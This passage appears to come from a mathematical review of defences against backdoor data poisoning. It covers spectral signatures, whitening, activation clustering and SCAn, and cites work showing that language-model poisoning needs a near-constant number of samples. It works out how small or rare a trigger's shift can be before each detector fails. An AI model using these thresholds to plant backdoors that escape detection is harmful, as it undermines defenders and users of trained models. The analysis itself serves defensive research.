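Equal noise variance is the least realistic assumption, since clean features vary much more in some directions than in others. *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008) is one of several works that allow a base covariance other than the identity. It keeps a few spikes but lets the remaining variances differ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, show that the threshold then depends on the whole distribution of the noise's singular values. For example, if most of the 4,096 directions have very little variance, they add little noise, and the effective dimension is smaller than 4,096.

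Even this more general result has conditions that a class of images may not meet. The largest singular value of the noise must lie at the edge of a continuous range of singular values, so the result doesn't apply when clean features vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. The signal must also have no special orientation relative to the noise, which would not hold for a trigger whose shift consistently falls in directions where clean features vary little.

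The spiked model also requires the number of spikes to stay fixed as the dimensions grow. *Data Field Theory* (Finotello, Lahoche and colleagues, 2026), a review of signal detection methods, reports that as few as 10 signal directions in matrices of size about 1,000 cause significant deviations from the theory. Subtypes within a class, such as different species and poses of birds, could easily produce that many directions. The samples are also not independent, because the network learned its features from the same images. The figures in the table are therefore estimates for an idealized class, and they probably understate the shift needed when the clean features have a few dominant directions.

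### Comparison with the guarantee of Tran and colleagues

Tran and colleagues extend their lemma to finite samples in a corollary. They keep its bound on the variance of each group, and also assume that ε is below 1/4 and that no sample lies more than a fixed multiple of the typical distance from its group's mean. The top singular vector of the sample then separates the groups with probability at least 9/10 if δ² ≥ 10σ²/ε and n is at least of the order of

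d log n / ε

The corollary does not specify the constant in its sample-size bound. If it is 1, then at ε = 4.8% the guarantee requires about 12,700 samples for 64 features and about 1.2 million for 4,096. The class has 5,250 samples. The guarantee also requires a shift of 14.5σ, compared with 4.4σ for the spiked threshold at d = 4,096.

The proof requires so many samples because it bounds the covariance of each group separately. The sample variance of the poisoned group must be at most (5/4)σ² in every direction, so the number of poisoned samples, εn, must exceed d by a factor of about log n. With only 250 poisoned samples in 4,096 dimensions, noise alone gives that group a variance of about 25σ² in some direction. But the poisoned group makes up only 1/21 of the class, so this adds at most about 1.2σ² to the variance of the whole class.

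The spiked calculation accounts for that weighting. For spherical groups with δ² = 10σ²/ε, about d samples bring v within about 20° of Δ. The corollary needs more samples but covers many more distributions. It is also affected by the factor missing from the proof of Lemma 3.1. With only as many samples as a CIFAR-10 class contains, the corollary gives no guarantee in 4,096 dimensions.

### A fixed number of poisoned samples

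An attacker controls the number of poisoned samples, m, more directly than the fraction. Substituting ε = m/n into the threshold and multiplying by n gives m(1 − ε)δ² > √(dn). When poison is rare, this is approximately

mδ² > √(dn)

If m and d stay the same while the defender collects more clean data, the required shift δ grows as the fourth root of n. For 250 poisoned samples and d = 4,096, it rises from 4.4 to 13.5 when the number of clean samples grows from 5,000 to 500,000. The extra data reduces the noise in the covariance, but it lowers the poisoned fraction ε faster. If ε stays fixed instead, the required shift falls as the inverse fourth root of n.

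Nadler's theorem assumes that ε stays fixed as n grows, so it does not strictly cover the case where m is fixed. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi treat the data as a low-rank signal matrix plus noise. When the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the threshold depends on the magnitude of the signal matrix, not on how many samples share the signal. The calculation therefore still holds when only m rows carry most of the signal.

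The growth is faster when one clean direction dominates. As the previous section showed, the added variance must then exceed λ − s_Δ², where λ is the variance in the dominant direction and s_Δ² is the within-group variance along Δ. With m fixed, this requires

δ² > n(λ − s_Δ²)/m

approximately, so δ must grow as √n. With standard deviations of 3 and 1 and 250 poisoned samples, the requirement rises from 13.3 to 127 as the clean class grows from 5,000 to 500,000. Extra clean data does nothing to reduce λ, because that variance is a real property of the clean images.

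This matters if a small, fixed number of samples is enough to plant a backdoor even when the dataset is large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads), with more data for larger models. The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly constant. They found the same pattern for poisoned fine-tuning data.

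Together, the two results suggest that spectral detection becomes harder as datasets grow. If the number of samples examined grew 43-fold, in proportion to the tokens, the required shift would grow 2.6-fold under equal noise and 6.6-fold with a dominant clean direction. This is an inference from the formulas. Souly and colleagues measured how many documents an attack needs, not how far the trigger moves the features. Larger models could produce larger shifts, which would offset some of the dilution, but they also tend to have more features, which would raise the noise. A language model's training documents are also not sorted by target label, so a defender would first have to decide which samples to compare.

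### Whitening

Whitening rescales the features so that clean samples have variance 1 in every direction, which prevents any clean direction from dominating. In the earlier two-axis case, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 and 5% of the class poisoned, a shift of 6 along axis 2 left the top singular vector on axis 1. Whitening divides every value on axis 1 by 3 and leaves axis 2 unchanged. The variances of the class change from 9 and 2.7 to 1 and 2.7, so the top singular vector is now on axis 2.

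In general, whitening replaces each feature vector h with Σ_D^(−1/2)(h − μ_D). This subtracts the clean mean and then divides the component along each natural axis of the clean covariance by the standard deviation on that axis. The shift becomes Σ_D^(−1/2)Δ, and its length, ρ, satisfies

ρ² = ΔᵀΣ_D⁻¹Δ = Σᵢ Δᵢ²/λᵢ

where Δᵢ is the component of the shift on axis i and λᵢ is the clean variance there. A small shift in a direction where clean samples hardly vary can therefore become a large one.

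The length ρ is also the largest gap, in clean standard deviations, that any single direction can provide. When δ was 10 and Δ made an angle of 60° with axis 1, the original top vector gave a gap of only about 2.6 standard deviations. Whitening turns the shift from (5, 8.7) into (1.7, 8.7), whose length is 8.8, the best gap available. If both groups have the same covariance and the defender knows it exactly, the top singular vector after whitening points along this shift however small it is. In a finite sample of Gaussian features, the condition for visibility is the spiked threshold with ρ in place of δ:

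ε(1 − ε)ρ² > √(d/n)

After whitening, the required shift for a fixed number of poisoned samples grows only as the fourth root of n, even if one clean direction dominated before.

Whitening does not help if the poisoned group is much wider than the clean group in some direction other than the shift. If the poisoned group's variance in that direction is w after whitening, the group adds ε(w − 1) to the class variance there, which can exceed what the shift adds along its own direction.

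### Why the clean covariance needs a robust estimate

The defender does not know which samples are clean, so they cannot compute Σ_D directly. Whitening with Σ_F, the covariance of the whole class, would erase the extra variance that reveals the poison, because it turns the class covariance into the identity for any mixture. In the two-axis case, it would divide axis 2 by √2.7, leaving a variance of exactly 1 on both axes.

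The estimate therefore has to stay close to the clean covariance while up to a fraction ε of the samples are corrupted. Hayase and colleagues use an estimator by Diakonikolas and colleagues that comes with such a guarantee for Gaussian data. With probability at least 9/10, its estimate Σ̂ satisfies

‖I − Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2)‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε))

where Σ is the true covariance of the clean data and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After whitening with a good estimate, the clean variance in every direction is then within about a constant times ε log(1/ε) of 1.

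This error determines how large the shift must be. The shift adds about ερ² to the variance after whitening, and to exceed an error of order ε log(1/ε) it needs ρ to be at least of the order of √(log(1/ε)). The poison fraction cancels except inside the logarithm. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, prove a theorem of this form. They study training across many clients, some of them malicious, but the result also applies to ordinary training. They assume that clean and poisoned features are both Gaussian, and that after whitening the poisoned group has variance at most ξ in every direction, with ξ below 1. If

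ρ ≥ C√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

for a suitable constant C, and the sample is large enough, then filtering reduces the poisoned fraction from ε to at most a constant times ε^q, with probability 9/10. The exponent q can be any positive whole number, but the constants depend on it.

As ε falls from 5% to 1%, √(log(1/ε)) rises only from 1.7 to 2.1, while the shift required by Lemma 3.1 rises from 11σ to 24.5σ. Much of the improvement comes from the Gaussian assumption, which rules out small, distant groups of clean samples that would look like poison. Requiring ξ < 1 also excludes a poisoned group that is wider than the clean one in any direction.

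### The cost in samples and the choice of dimension

The estimator's guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues' theorem requires more, on the order of d²/ε³. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, each the mean of a product of two features. Estimating it robustly is therefore like estimating a mean with millions of entries from corrupted data.

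According to Hayase and colleagues, an exponential-time estimator needs only on the order of d samples. They also cite a lower bound as evidence that a fast method probably can't work with many fewer than d². With every constant set to 1, a requirement of d²/ε² samples at d = 4,096 and ε = 4.8% is about 7.4 billion, more than a million times the size of the class.

Even without poison, 5,000 samples are too few to whiten 4,096 features reliably. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, some directions with a true variance of 1 have a sample variance of about 0.009. Whitening would then multiply new clean data by more than 10 in those directions, giving it a variance of about 111. A defender could instead divide each feature by its own standard deviation, which requires only 4,096 estimates. This works in the two-axis case because the axes are the features, but it leaves large variances wherever many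 features rise and fall together.

Hayase and colleagues therefore project the features onto the top k singular vectors of the class before estimating the clean covariance. If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction that separates the groups. In the two-axis case, projecting with k = 1 keeps only axis 1 and loses the shift completely. More generally, when Δ lies along a natural axis of the within-group covariance, the projection keeps that axis only if its variance, including the ε(1 − ε)δ² that the shift adds, is among the k largest.

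With equal noise in all 4,096 dimensions, reducing the data to its top 64 singular vectors does not lower the required shift from 4.4 to 1.6. The defender chooses those vectors using a noisy 4,096-dimensional covariance estimated from a finite sample, and a shift well below 4.4 has almost no effect on them. The 1.6 figure applies only if the features originally had 64 dimensions or if the defender reduced them without using that covariance.

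If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which the clean features have heavy tails. Rare but legitimate images then lie far from the rest, and with so few samples the robust estimator can treat them as corrupted or treat poisoned images as ordinary variation. Hayase and colleagues found that k had to be at most about 55 for one attack and at least about 85 for another, so they choose it separately for each dataset. These values are far larger than the theory supports for a class of 5,250 images. Even if the constants in d²/ε² were 1, k = 60 would require about 1.6 million samples, so the evidence for whitening a class of this size has to come from experiments.

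## When clustering and mixture fitting recover the two groups

Clustering sorts the samples of a class into two groups without first finding a direction of large variance. It still depends on much the same quantities as the top singular vector, because k-means also uses squared distances. If the clean features vary widely in one direction, k-means may split the clean samples in two and leave poisoned samples in both parts.

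### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues, activation clustering, needs no trusted data. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample.
2. Separate the samples by label, and reduce each label's activations to 10 numbers per sample with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
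3. Split each label's samples into two clusters using k-means with k = 2 (2-means).
4. Test whether either cluster is poisoned.

Reducing the activations to 6 or 14 components gave roughly the same results. Chen and colleagues also tried Gaussian mixtures and other clustering methods, but found 2-means the most effective in speed and accuracy.

The last step has to distinguish a poisoned class from a clean class that 2-means has simply cut in two. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests:

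- **Relative size.** A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, while a poisoned class splits into a large cluster and a small one. If the defender believes that an attacker can poison at most 15% of a label, a cluster smaller than that is suspicious.
- **Silhouette score.** For each sample, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b). It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when the split is arbitrary.
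- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the samples left out. It should still classify clean birds as birds, but it should classify stamped planes as planes, because it never learned the trigger. The score is the number of samples assigned to their own label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class. A score below 1 indicates poison.

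### Results on digits, road signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues first poisoned MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the trigger, they inverted a small pattern of pixels in one corner of each poisoned image, and they labeled the image as the next digit. With 10% of each class poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the network's features separated the groups much better than the pixels did. With 33% poisoned, clustering the raw pixels sorted 90.8% correctly.

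In a set of American road signs, researchers added an image of a sticky note to stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. The method sorted every sample correctly at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. The researchers could not plant this backdoor at rates of 10% or less. In a set of film reviews, they added the word "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method made no errors at a poisoning rate of 10%.

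The method sorted 99.9% of the samples correctly in the experiment with the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, although a class with natural subgroups might be expected to split along those instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network never had to learn the differences between these digits once they shared a label, but still had to distinguish all three from the 4s, 5s and 6s that the poisoned samples came from.

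The comparison of the tests covered ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version. Exclusionary reclassification separated the two versions completely, with scores of 0.13 or less for poisoned classes and 3.5 or more for clean ones. The silhouette scores overlapped, at 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. Most clean classes split fairly evenly, but two split 70/30, so a size limit above 30% would have flagged them.

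In all of these experiments, poisoned samples made up at least 9% of the target label. The results therefore provide little evidence about lower poisoning rates, where the theory predicts difficulty.

### When 2-means prefers the poisoned group

2-means looks for the split that minimizes the average squared distance from each sample to the centre of its cluster. Without a split, this average is the total variance of the class, summed over all features. Splitting the class into parts with shares p and 1 − p and means m₁ and m₂ lowers it by

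p(1 − p)‖m₁ − m₂‖²

Splitting the class into its true groups lowers the average squared distance to the mean by ε(1 − ε)δ², which is exactly the variance that the mean shift adds. This follows from the same algebra as the covariance identity.

The main alternative is a cut through the middle of the clean samples. If the features along some axis are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the means of the two halves lie √(2/π) × s, or about 0.80s, on either side of the centre. The gap is 1.60s, so with p = 1/2 the cut lowers the average squared distance to the cluster mean by (2/π)s², or about 0.64s². *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) proves that the best way to cut a single Gaussian is across its direction of largest variance, which gives this reduction.

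If λ is the largest variance within the groups, 2-means prefers the poisoned group when

ε(1 − ε)δ² > (2/π)λ

In the earlier two-axis case, both groups have standard deviation 3 on axis 1 and 1 on axis 2, and the shift lies on axis 2. The shift must exceed 8.0 when ε = 10%, 11.0 when ε = 5%, and 24.1 when ε = 1%.

This comparison is approximate and assumes unlimited samples. It considers only two of the many possible splits, and it assumes that a boundary midway between the group means separates the groups almost perfectly. In practice, k-means can also end up with the worse of the two splits, depending on its starting centres.

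When the shift is too small, the relative size test can classify a poisoned class as clean. With δ = 6 and ε = 5%, isolating the poison lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centers by 1.7, while splitting the class in half along axis 1 lowers it by 5.7. 2-means therefore splits along axis 1 and puts about half of the poison in each cluster. The class passes the test because the two clusters are nearly equal in size.

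Small groups are hard to recover because isolating one reduces the total squared distance roughly in proportion to its size, while the reduction from halving the clean group hardly changes. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, illustrate this with an elongated cloud of 60 points and two distant outliers. Separating the outliers leaves 67% of the total squared distance, but cutting the cloud in two leaves only 43%, so 2-means cuts the cloud. They found the same problem in gene-expression data from 551 kidney tumours, three of which lay well apart from the rest. Raising k from 2 to 3 did not isolate the three tumours, because k-means used the extra cluster to divide a large group.

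Their remedy is to divide each cluster's sum of squared distances by a power of the cluster's size, so that small clusters count for more. In the 62-point example, dividing by the square root of the size isolates the outliers. Dividing by the size itself overcorrects and tends to split off one or two extreme points, regardless of the data's structure. A defender who used this remedy to find rarer poison would risk splitting off a few unusual clean images in the same way.

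The break-even formula also agrees with what is known for groups of equal size. Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*, study two equal Gaussian groups whose means are a apart on axis 1. The variances are σ₁² on axis 1 and σ₂² on axis 2. If the two centres must be symmetric about the overall mean, they prove that 2-means cuts between the groups whenever

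σ₂² < σ₁² + a²/4

This is also the condition for the top singular vector to lie along the shift. For a = 6 and σ₁ = 1, the condition guarantees the correct cut when σ₂² is below 10. Their theorem guarantees the wrong cut only when σ₂² is above 83, so neither guarantee applies between 10 and 83. The break-even formula puts the switch from the correct cut to the wrong one at about 14. They also show that when 2-means makes the wrong cut, a significance test based on its objective can miss the groups no matter how many samples there are.

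### How ICA changes the comparison

Activation clustering applies 2-means after ICA, which makes the condition easier to meet. The usual ICA algorithms project the data onto the top singular vectors, rescale each component to variance 1, and rotate the components. The rescaling affects 2-means, but the rotation does not, since it leaves all distances unchanged.

The rescaling uses the covariance of the whole class, so it removes the extra variance that the shift adds. It doesn't remove the two separate peaks in the distribution along Δ, and 2-means can still use those. Cutting a Gaussian component in half removes 2/π of its variance. If s_Δ² is the variance within the groups along Δ, splitting that component by true group removes the share

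ε(1 − ε)δ² / (s_Δ² + ε(1 − ε)δ²)

This exceeds 2/π when ε(1 − ε)δ² is greater than about 1.75s_Δ². The largest clean variance, λ, no longer appears in the condition. In the two-axis case with ε = 5%, the required shift falls from 11.0 to 6.1. This lower threshold may be why Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective than projection onto the top singular vectors. However, the first step must keep the shift, so when Δ lies along a natural axis, the class variance on that axis must be among the ten largest.

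### A guarantee for k-means with unequal groups

The break-even formula assumes Gaussian features, but the required shift also grows as 1/√ε under much weaker assumptions. Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, assume only that every point lies within a distance D of its group's centre. They prove that the true grouping is the best 2-means split if

δ/D > 2 + 2/√ε

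where ε is the share of the smaller group. This requires δ to exceed 10.9D at 5% and 22D at 1%.

In the worst case, the separation δ needed to recover the two groups grows in proportion to 1/√ε. For example, if half of the clean points lie at each end of their ball, splitting the clean group in half lowers the average squared distance by about D². Separating the poisoned points from the clean ones lowers it by as much only if δ is at least about D/√ε.

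The guarantee is of little use for raw network features, because D must cover even the most distant sample. With 4,096 features of variance 1, a typical sample lies a distance of 64 from its centre, so at ε = 5% the guarantee requires a shift of about 700.

Using plain distances instead of squared ones makes a method less sensitive to outliers, but it weakens Li and Cao's guarantee for small groups. For points along a line, the condition becomes δ/D > 2 + 1/ε, so the ratio must exceed 22 when the small group makes up 5% of the points and 102 when it makes up 1%.

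### A mixture model with a shared covariance

A defender who knew the clean covariance could stop wide clean directions from dominating. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, estimate it from images of all the classes together. Their detector, SCAn, models the feature vector of an image in class t as

r = μ_t + e

where μ_t is a vector for the class and e is the variation of the individual image. In face recognition, μ_t would represent a person's identity and e their pose, expression and lighting. The central assumption is that e follows the same distribution in every class, with a single covariance S. A poisoned class has two class vectors, μ₁ for clean samples and μ₂ for poisoned ones, so μ₂ − μ₁ is the mean shift Δ.

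This model follows from two simpler assumptions. If the trigger adds the same vector to every plane, the stamped planes have the same covariance as ordinary planes. If ordinary planes and birds also have the same covariance, then so do the stamped planes and the birds.

SCAn first estimates S from a small set of clean images. It uses expectation–maximization, which alternates between two steps. Given S and the covariance S_μ of the class vectors, the first step estimates the class vector and the individual variations for each class. The next step recalculates both covariances from these estimates. For a class with m clean images and average feature vector r̄, the estimated class vector simplifies to

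m S_μ (m S_μ + S)⁻¹ r̄

This is the class average moved slightly towards zero. For a single feature with S_μ = 4, S = 1 and m = 10, it is 40/41 of the average, and it approaches the average as m grows.

SCAn then tries to divide each class into two groups:

1. Assign each sample to group 1 or group 2 at random.
2. Estimate μ₁ and μ₂ from the current groups.
3. Compute the discriminant direction v = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).
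4. Project every sample on v and reassign it according to whether the projection is above or below t = ½(μ₁ᵀS⁻¹μ₁ − μ₂ᵀS⁻¹μ₂).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the assignments settle.

Samples above t belong to group 1, since v points from μ₂ towards μ₁. The published formula has this inequality the wrong way round.

The direction v gives the largest possible gap between the projected means relative to the spread within the groups. This relative gap is ρ, the length of the shift after whitening.

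A sample at the cutoff t is equally far from both means when distance is measured by (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ), which is the ordinary squared distance after whitening with S. Apart from the small adjustment to the means, SCAn's alternating assignment is therefore 2-means on whitened features. Halving the clean group across any direction perpendicular to the shift now lowers the average squared distance by only 2/π. Isolating the poison lowers it more when ε(1 − ε)ρ² > 2/π.

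At ε = 5% this gives ρ > 3.7, which is slightly too low. The groups still overlap at that distance, and a cut along Δ that groups some clean samples with the poison does better than either of the other splits. With the best cut along Δ for two Gaussian groups, poison makes up most of the smaller cluster only once ρ reaches about 4.7.

### Testing one group against two

To decide whether a class is poisoned, SCAn compares how well one group and two groups fit its n samples. With μ_j as the mean of the group to which a sample belongs, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, doubled, is

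J = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)]

Tang and colleagues treat J as having a chi-squared distribution when the class is clean, citing Wilks' theorem, a standard result about likelihood ratios. They subtract the k degrees of freedom from J and divide by √(2k). They then measure how far each class's score is from the median score, in units of a robust estimate of the spread between classes. If this distance exceeds e², about 7.4, SCAn reports the class as poisoned.

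The chi-squared approximation is not valid here. Chakravarti and colleagues explain that the usual conditions for such tests fail for mixtures, so the distribution of the likelihood ratio is very hard to derive. J is n times the amount by which 2-means lowers the average squared distance in the whitened features. Because 2-means can split even a clean Gaussian class in half, J is about 0.64n for such a class, or 3,200 for 5,000 images. Tang and colleagues' stated confidence of more than 1 − 10⁻⁹ therefore has no theoretical support.

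Comparing the classes with one another largely avoids this problem. If k is the same for every class, it cancels when SCAn subtracts the median and divides by the spread. SCAn then searches for classes with an unusual J, and the inflated baseline does no harm if the clean classes share it. The comparison works best when the classes are similar in size, since J grows with n.

The comparison can also reveal a poisoned class when the two groups are still too close together to sort. At ε = 5% and ρ = 3, the best split gives J of about 0.84 per sample, compared with 0.64 for a clean class. But nearly 90% of the smaller cluster is clean, so a defender who deleted it would mostly remove clean samples.

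### What the shared covariance gains and costs

Estimating S from all the classes gives the defender more samples than any one class would, and keeps the poison in a suspect class from distorting the covariance used to examine that class. Hayase and colleagues have to use a robust estimator for whitening because they don't assume the defender has any clean images.

Tang and colleagues usually took 10% of each dataset as clean images, but found that 0.3% could be enough. SCAn also still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. These results are better than the size of the covariance matrix would suggest. Their network for GTSRB (39,209 traffic-sign images in 43 classes) has 512 features. With 1,000 clean images, under the Marchenko–Pastur law, directions with a true variance of 1 would have sample variances between about 0.08 and 2.9.

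The drawback of whitening with the shared variance is that it assumes all classes vary in the same way. If the clean bird features have w times the shared variance in some direction, cutting them in half there lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centers by (2/π)w after whitening. Clustering will favor that cut unless splitting off the poisoned inputs lowers the average more. A clean class with w well above 1 could also cause a false alarm. In a set of face images, Tang and colleagues found that people photographed both as babies and as adults scored higher than other clean classes, but still well below poisoned ones.

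Comparing classes also requires most of them to be clean. With 1% of GTSRB as clean data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. With 18% as clean data, it could handle 21 target classes out of 43. It cannot be expected to work once more than half of the classes are poisoned, because the median class is then poisoned.

Tang and colleagues used ordinary attacks to backdoor 1,376 networks trained on GTSRB and 320 trained on CIFAR-10. SCAn and activation clustering both detected 99.5% of the target classes without a false alarm. The two methods differed greatly only when the trigger worked on a single source class. In that case, detecting 95% of the target classes in GTSRB meant also flagging 77.5% of clean classes with activation clustering, compared with 0.15% with SCAn.

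None of these experiments tests poison that is rare within the target label. The single-source attacks on GTSRB used 800 poisoned images, which is 2% of the training set but about 47% of a typical target label, because an average class has only 912 clean images. The corresponding attacks on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 poisoned images, or 17% of the target label.

### The criteria compared

The table gives the shift each criterion needs in the two-axis case, assuming unlimited samples. The variance on the wide axis, λ, is 9, and the variance along the shift, s_Δ², is 1.

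| Criterion | Approximate condition | δ at ε = 10% | δ at ε = 5% | δ at ε = 1% | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top singular vector | ε(1 − ε)δ² > λ − s_Δ² | 9.4 | 13.0 | 28.4 | An upper bound on ε |
| 2-means on raw features | ε(1 − ε)δ² > 0.64λ | 8.0 | 11.0 | 24.1 | A test of whether the split is real |
| 2-means after ICA | ε(1 − ε)δ² > 1.75s_Δ² | 4.4 | 6.1 | 13.3 | A shift within the components kept |
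| Shared-covariance mixture | ε(1 − ε)ρ² > 0.64, or more if the groups overlap | 3.6 | 4.7 | 8.9 | Clean images, equal covariances and mostly clean classes |

Here, 2-means on raw features has a small advantage over the top singular vector because the clean features vary little in the direction of the shift Δ. If the clean variance were equal in every direction, the top singular vector would point along Δ for a shift of any size, while 2-means would still need a minimum separation between the two groups.

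SCAn's cutoff lies midway between the two means, regardless of group size. A mixture model that also estimated ε would move the cutoff towards the poisoned mean by ln((1 − ε)/ε)/ρ standard deviations. At ε = 5% and ρ = 4.7, the shift is about 0.6 standard deviations, so fewer clean samples would be assigned to the poisoned group.

### Rare poison in large classes

Whitening slows the growth of the required shift ρ as clean data accumulates for spectral methods, but not for 2-means. With m poisoned samples among n, the whitened condition for 2-means is approximately mρ² > 0.64n, so for fixed m, ρ must grow as √n. With 250 poisoned samples, the required ρ rises from about 4.8 to 36 as the clean class grows from 5,000 to 500,000. At 500,000, the top singular vector requires a ρ of only 13.5 in 4,096 dimensions.

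In *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*, Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study how to cluster Gaussian groups of unequal size with equal noise in every direction. They note that existing guarantees for running k-means on data reduced to its top singular vectors require a separation of order 1/√β. For two groups, β is twice the smaller group's share of the samples. They also warn against judging such methods by their average error. If 5% of samples are poisoned (ε = 5%), a method that labels every sample clean has an error rate of only 5% but finds no poison.

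Dong and colleagues start from the fact that the covariance is half the average of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over all pairs of samples x and y. When both samples come from the same group, the difference x − y contains only noise. The informative pairs, with one sample from each group, make up 2ε(1 − ε) of all pairs, which is 9.5% at ε = 5% and 2% at ε = 1%. They therefore keep only pairs that are at least a chosen distance apart, which favours pairs from different groups. The user needs a lower bound on the separation between the groups to choose that distance.

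For two groups with d features and noise variance 1, their clustering guarantee requires δ² to be at least of the order of h + √(dh), where

h = 1 + max(0, ln(n/(d + m))) + (d + m + ln n)/m

Suppose there are 64 features and 250 poisoned samples, and the unspecified constant is 1. The required shift then rises only from 4.8 to 5.9 as the clean class grows from 5,000 to 500,000 samples. With 4,096 features and 5,000 clean samples, the required shift is about 17.

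This improvement requires equal noise. In the two-axis case, many of the most distant pairs would be clean samples at opposite ends of axis 1, so selecting distant pairs could strengthen the wrong direction. A defender would have to whiten the features first, which again requires a good estimate of the clean covariance.

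## Why training gives the trigger a common direction

The conditions so far specify how large a shift each method needs. They don't explain why training would produce a shift that large from a trigger as small as one pixel, or why the trigger would move every image in a similar direction. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies the trigger. This explains why a trigger moves each image's features, but it leaves open whether the poisoned samples end up apart from the clean ones.

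### The amplification argument

In the running example, every training image with the stamped pixel has the label "bird", so responding strongly to the pixel lowers the network's loss on all 500 poisoned images at once. Tran and colleagues reasoned that training would strengthen this response, making the poisoned images increasingly distinct from the clean ones in the network's features, though they call this an assumption in their conclusion.

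They also tried their method on the raw images, where the signal was too weak to detect. A rough calculation shows why. With pixel values between 0 and 1, recolouring one pixel shifts an image by at most √3. At ε = 9.1%, this shift adds at most 0.25 to the variance of the class. If the overall brightness of the bird images has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance along the direction in which all 3,072 pixel values increase together is about 31. The network's features must therefore give the pixel far more weight, relative to brightness, than the raw image does.

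A single training step shows where a common direction could come from. The last layer gives each class k a score w_k·h + b_k, where w_k is the class's read-out vector, and converts the scores into probabilities p_k. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss on a stamped plane labelled "bird" falls fastest when its features move in the direction

w_bird − Σ_k p_k w_k

If the network has already learned to recognise planes but not the trigger, it assigns nearly all the probability to "plane" for every stamped plane, so the direction is close to w_bird − w_plane for all of them.

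Suppose that a single linear layer computes the features as h = Ax and that the trigger adds αv to the image. The trigger then moves the features of every image by the same vector, αAv. One training step with learning rate η changes this displacement by approximately

ηα² × (the sum of the directions above over the poisoned samples)

The clean images also contribute, but their contributions largely cancel if the amount of v in a clean image is unrelated to its label. The displacement therefore grows along w_bird − w_plane, at a rate proportional to the number of poisoned samples and to α². In a real network, nonlinear layers respond differently to different images, so the displacements are at most similar, not identical.

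### The displacement needed to change a label

At the last layer, the argument becomes an exact inequality. Let M(x) be the margin of a clean plane image x, which is its plane score minus its bird score. If the trigger moves the image's features by d(x), the bird score overtakes the plane score only when

(w_bird − w_plane)·d(x) > M(x)

The displacement must therefore be longer than M(x)/‖w_bird − w_plane‖, the distance from the image's features to the boundary between the two classes. Every displacement that changes a plane into a bird has a positive component along the same vector, w_bird − w_plane.

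In the earlier example with two features, a trigger had to move the average plane by more than 4 along the first axis, and all three displacements did. The inequality doesn't restrict movement along the second axis, so some triggered images could move up and others down.

If the trigger works on several source classes, each class has its own difference vector, such as w_bird − w_plane or w_bird − w_car. When the read-out vectors are equally spaced, any two of these differences are 60° apart. Successful displacements from different classes can therefore share a large component without being equal.

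### Why the mean shift can still be zero

The inequality bounds the trigger displacement, but detection depends on the mean shift Δ. Averaging the scores over each group gives

(w_bird − w_plane)·Δ = M_P − M_D

where M_P is the average bird score minus the average plane score for the poisoned samples, and M_D is the same difference for the clean birds. The biases b_k cancel. Along the direction in which the trigger must move the features, the mean shift therefore depends only on how much more confidently the network classifies one group than the other. Both groups have the label "bird", so training raises both M_P and M_D. Nothing in the amplification argument requires them to differ.

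Neural collapse is an extreme case, observed in classifiers trained long after they fit every training image. The last-layer features of images with the same label contract towards a single point, and the class means become equally spaced. If a poisoned class collapsed this way, the stamped planes and the clean birds would contract to the same point, because they share a label. The trigger would then move every training plane by the same vector, from the plane mean to the bird mean, and the mean shift between stamped planes and clean birds would be zero.

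Given this objection, the argument doesn't prove that the groups separate, but they may still be separable. The spread within each group also shrinks during collapse, and detection depends on the ratio of the shift to the spread. If the shift halves while the standard deviation falls to a third of its original value, the groups become easier to separate. Theories of neural collapse also usually treat the features as free variables, which ignores how hard it may be for the earlier layers to map a stamped plane and a real bird to the same point.

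Most directions in feature space also have no effect on the prediction. With ten classes, the differences between read-out vectors span at most nine dimensions. If the last layer receives 64 features, the features of a stamped airplane image can keep traces of the airplane or the pixel in at least 55 other dimensions without raising the classification loss. A mean shift could persist there, but the inequality does not imply one. Finding out what training does with the trigger requires solving for the trained model, which two papers from 2026 do in simple cases.

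### A linear classifier trained on poisoned data

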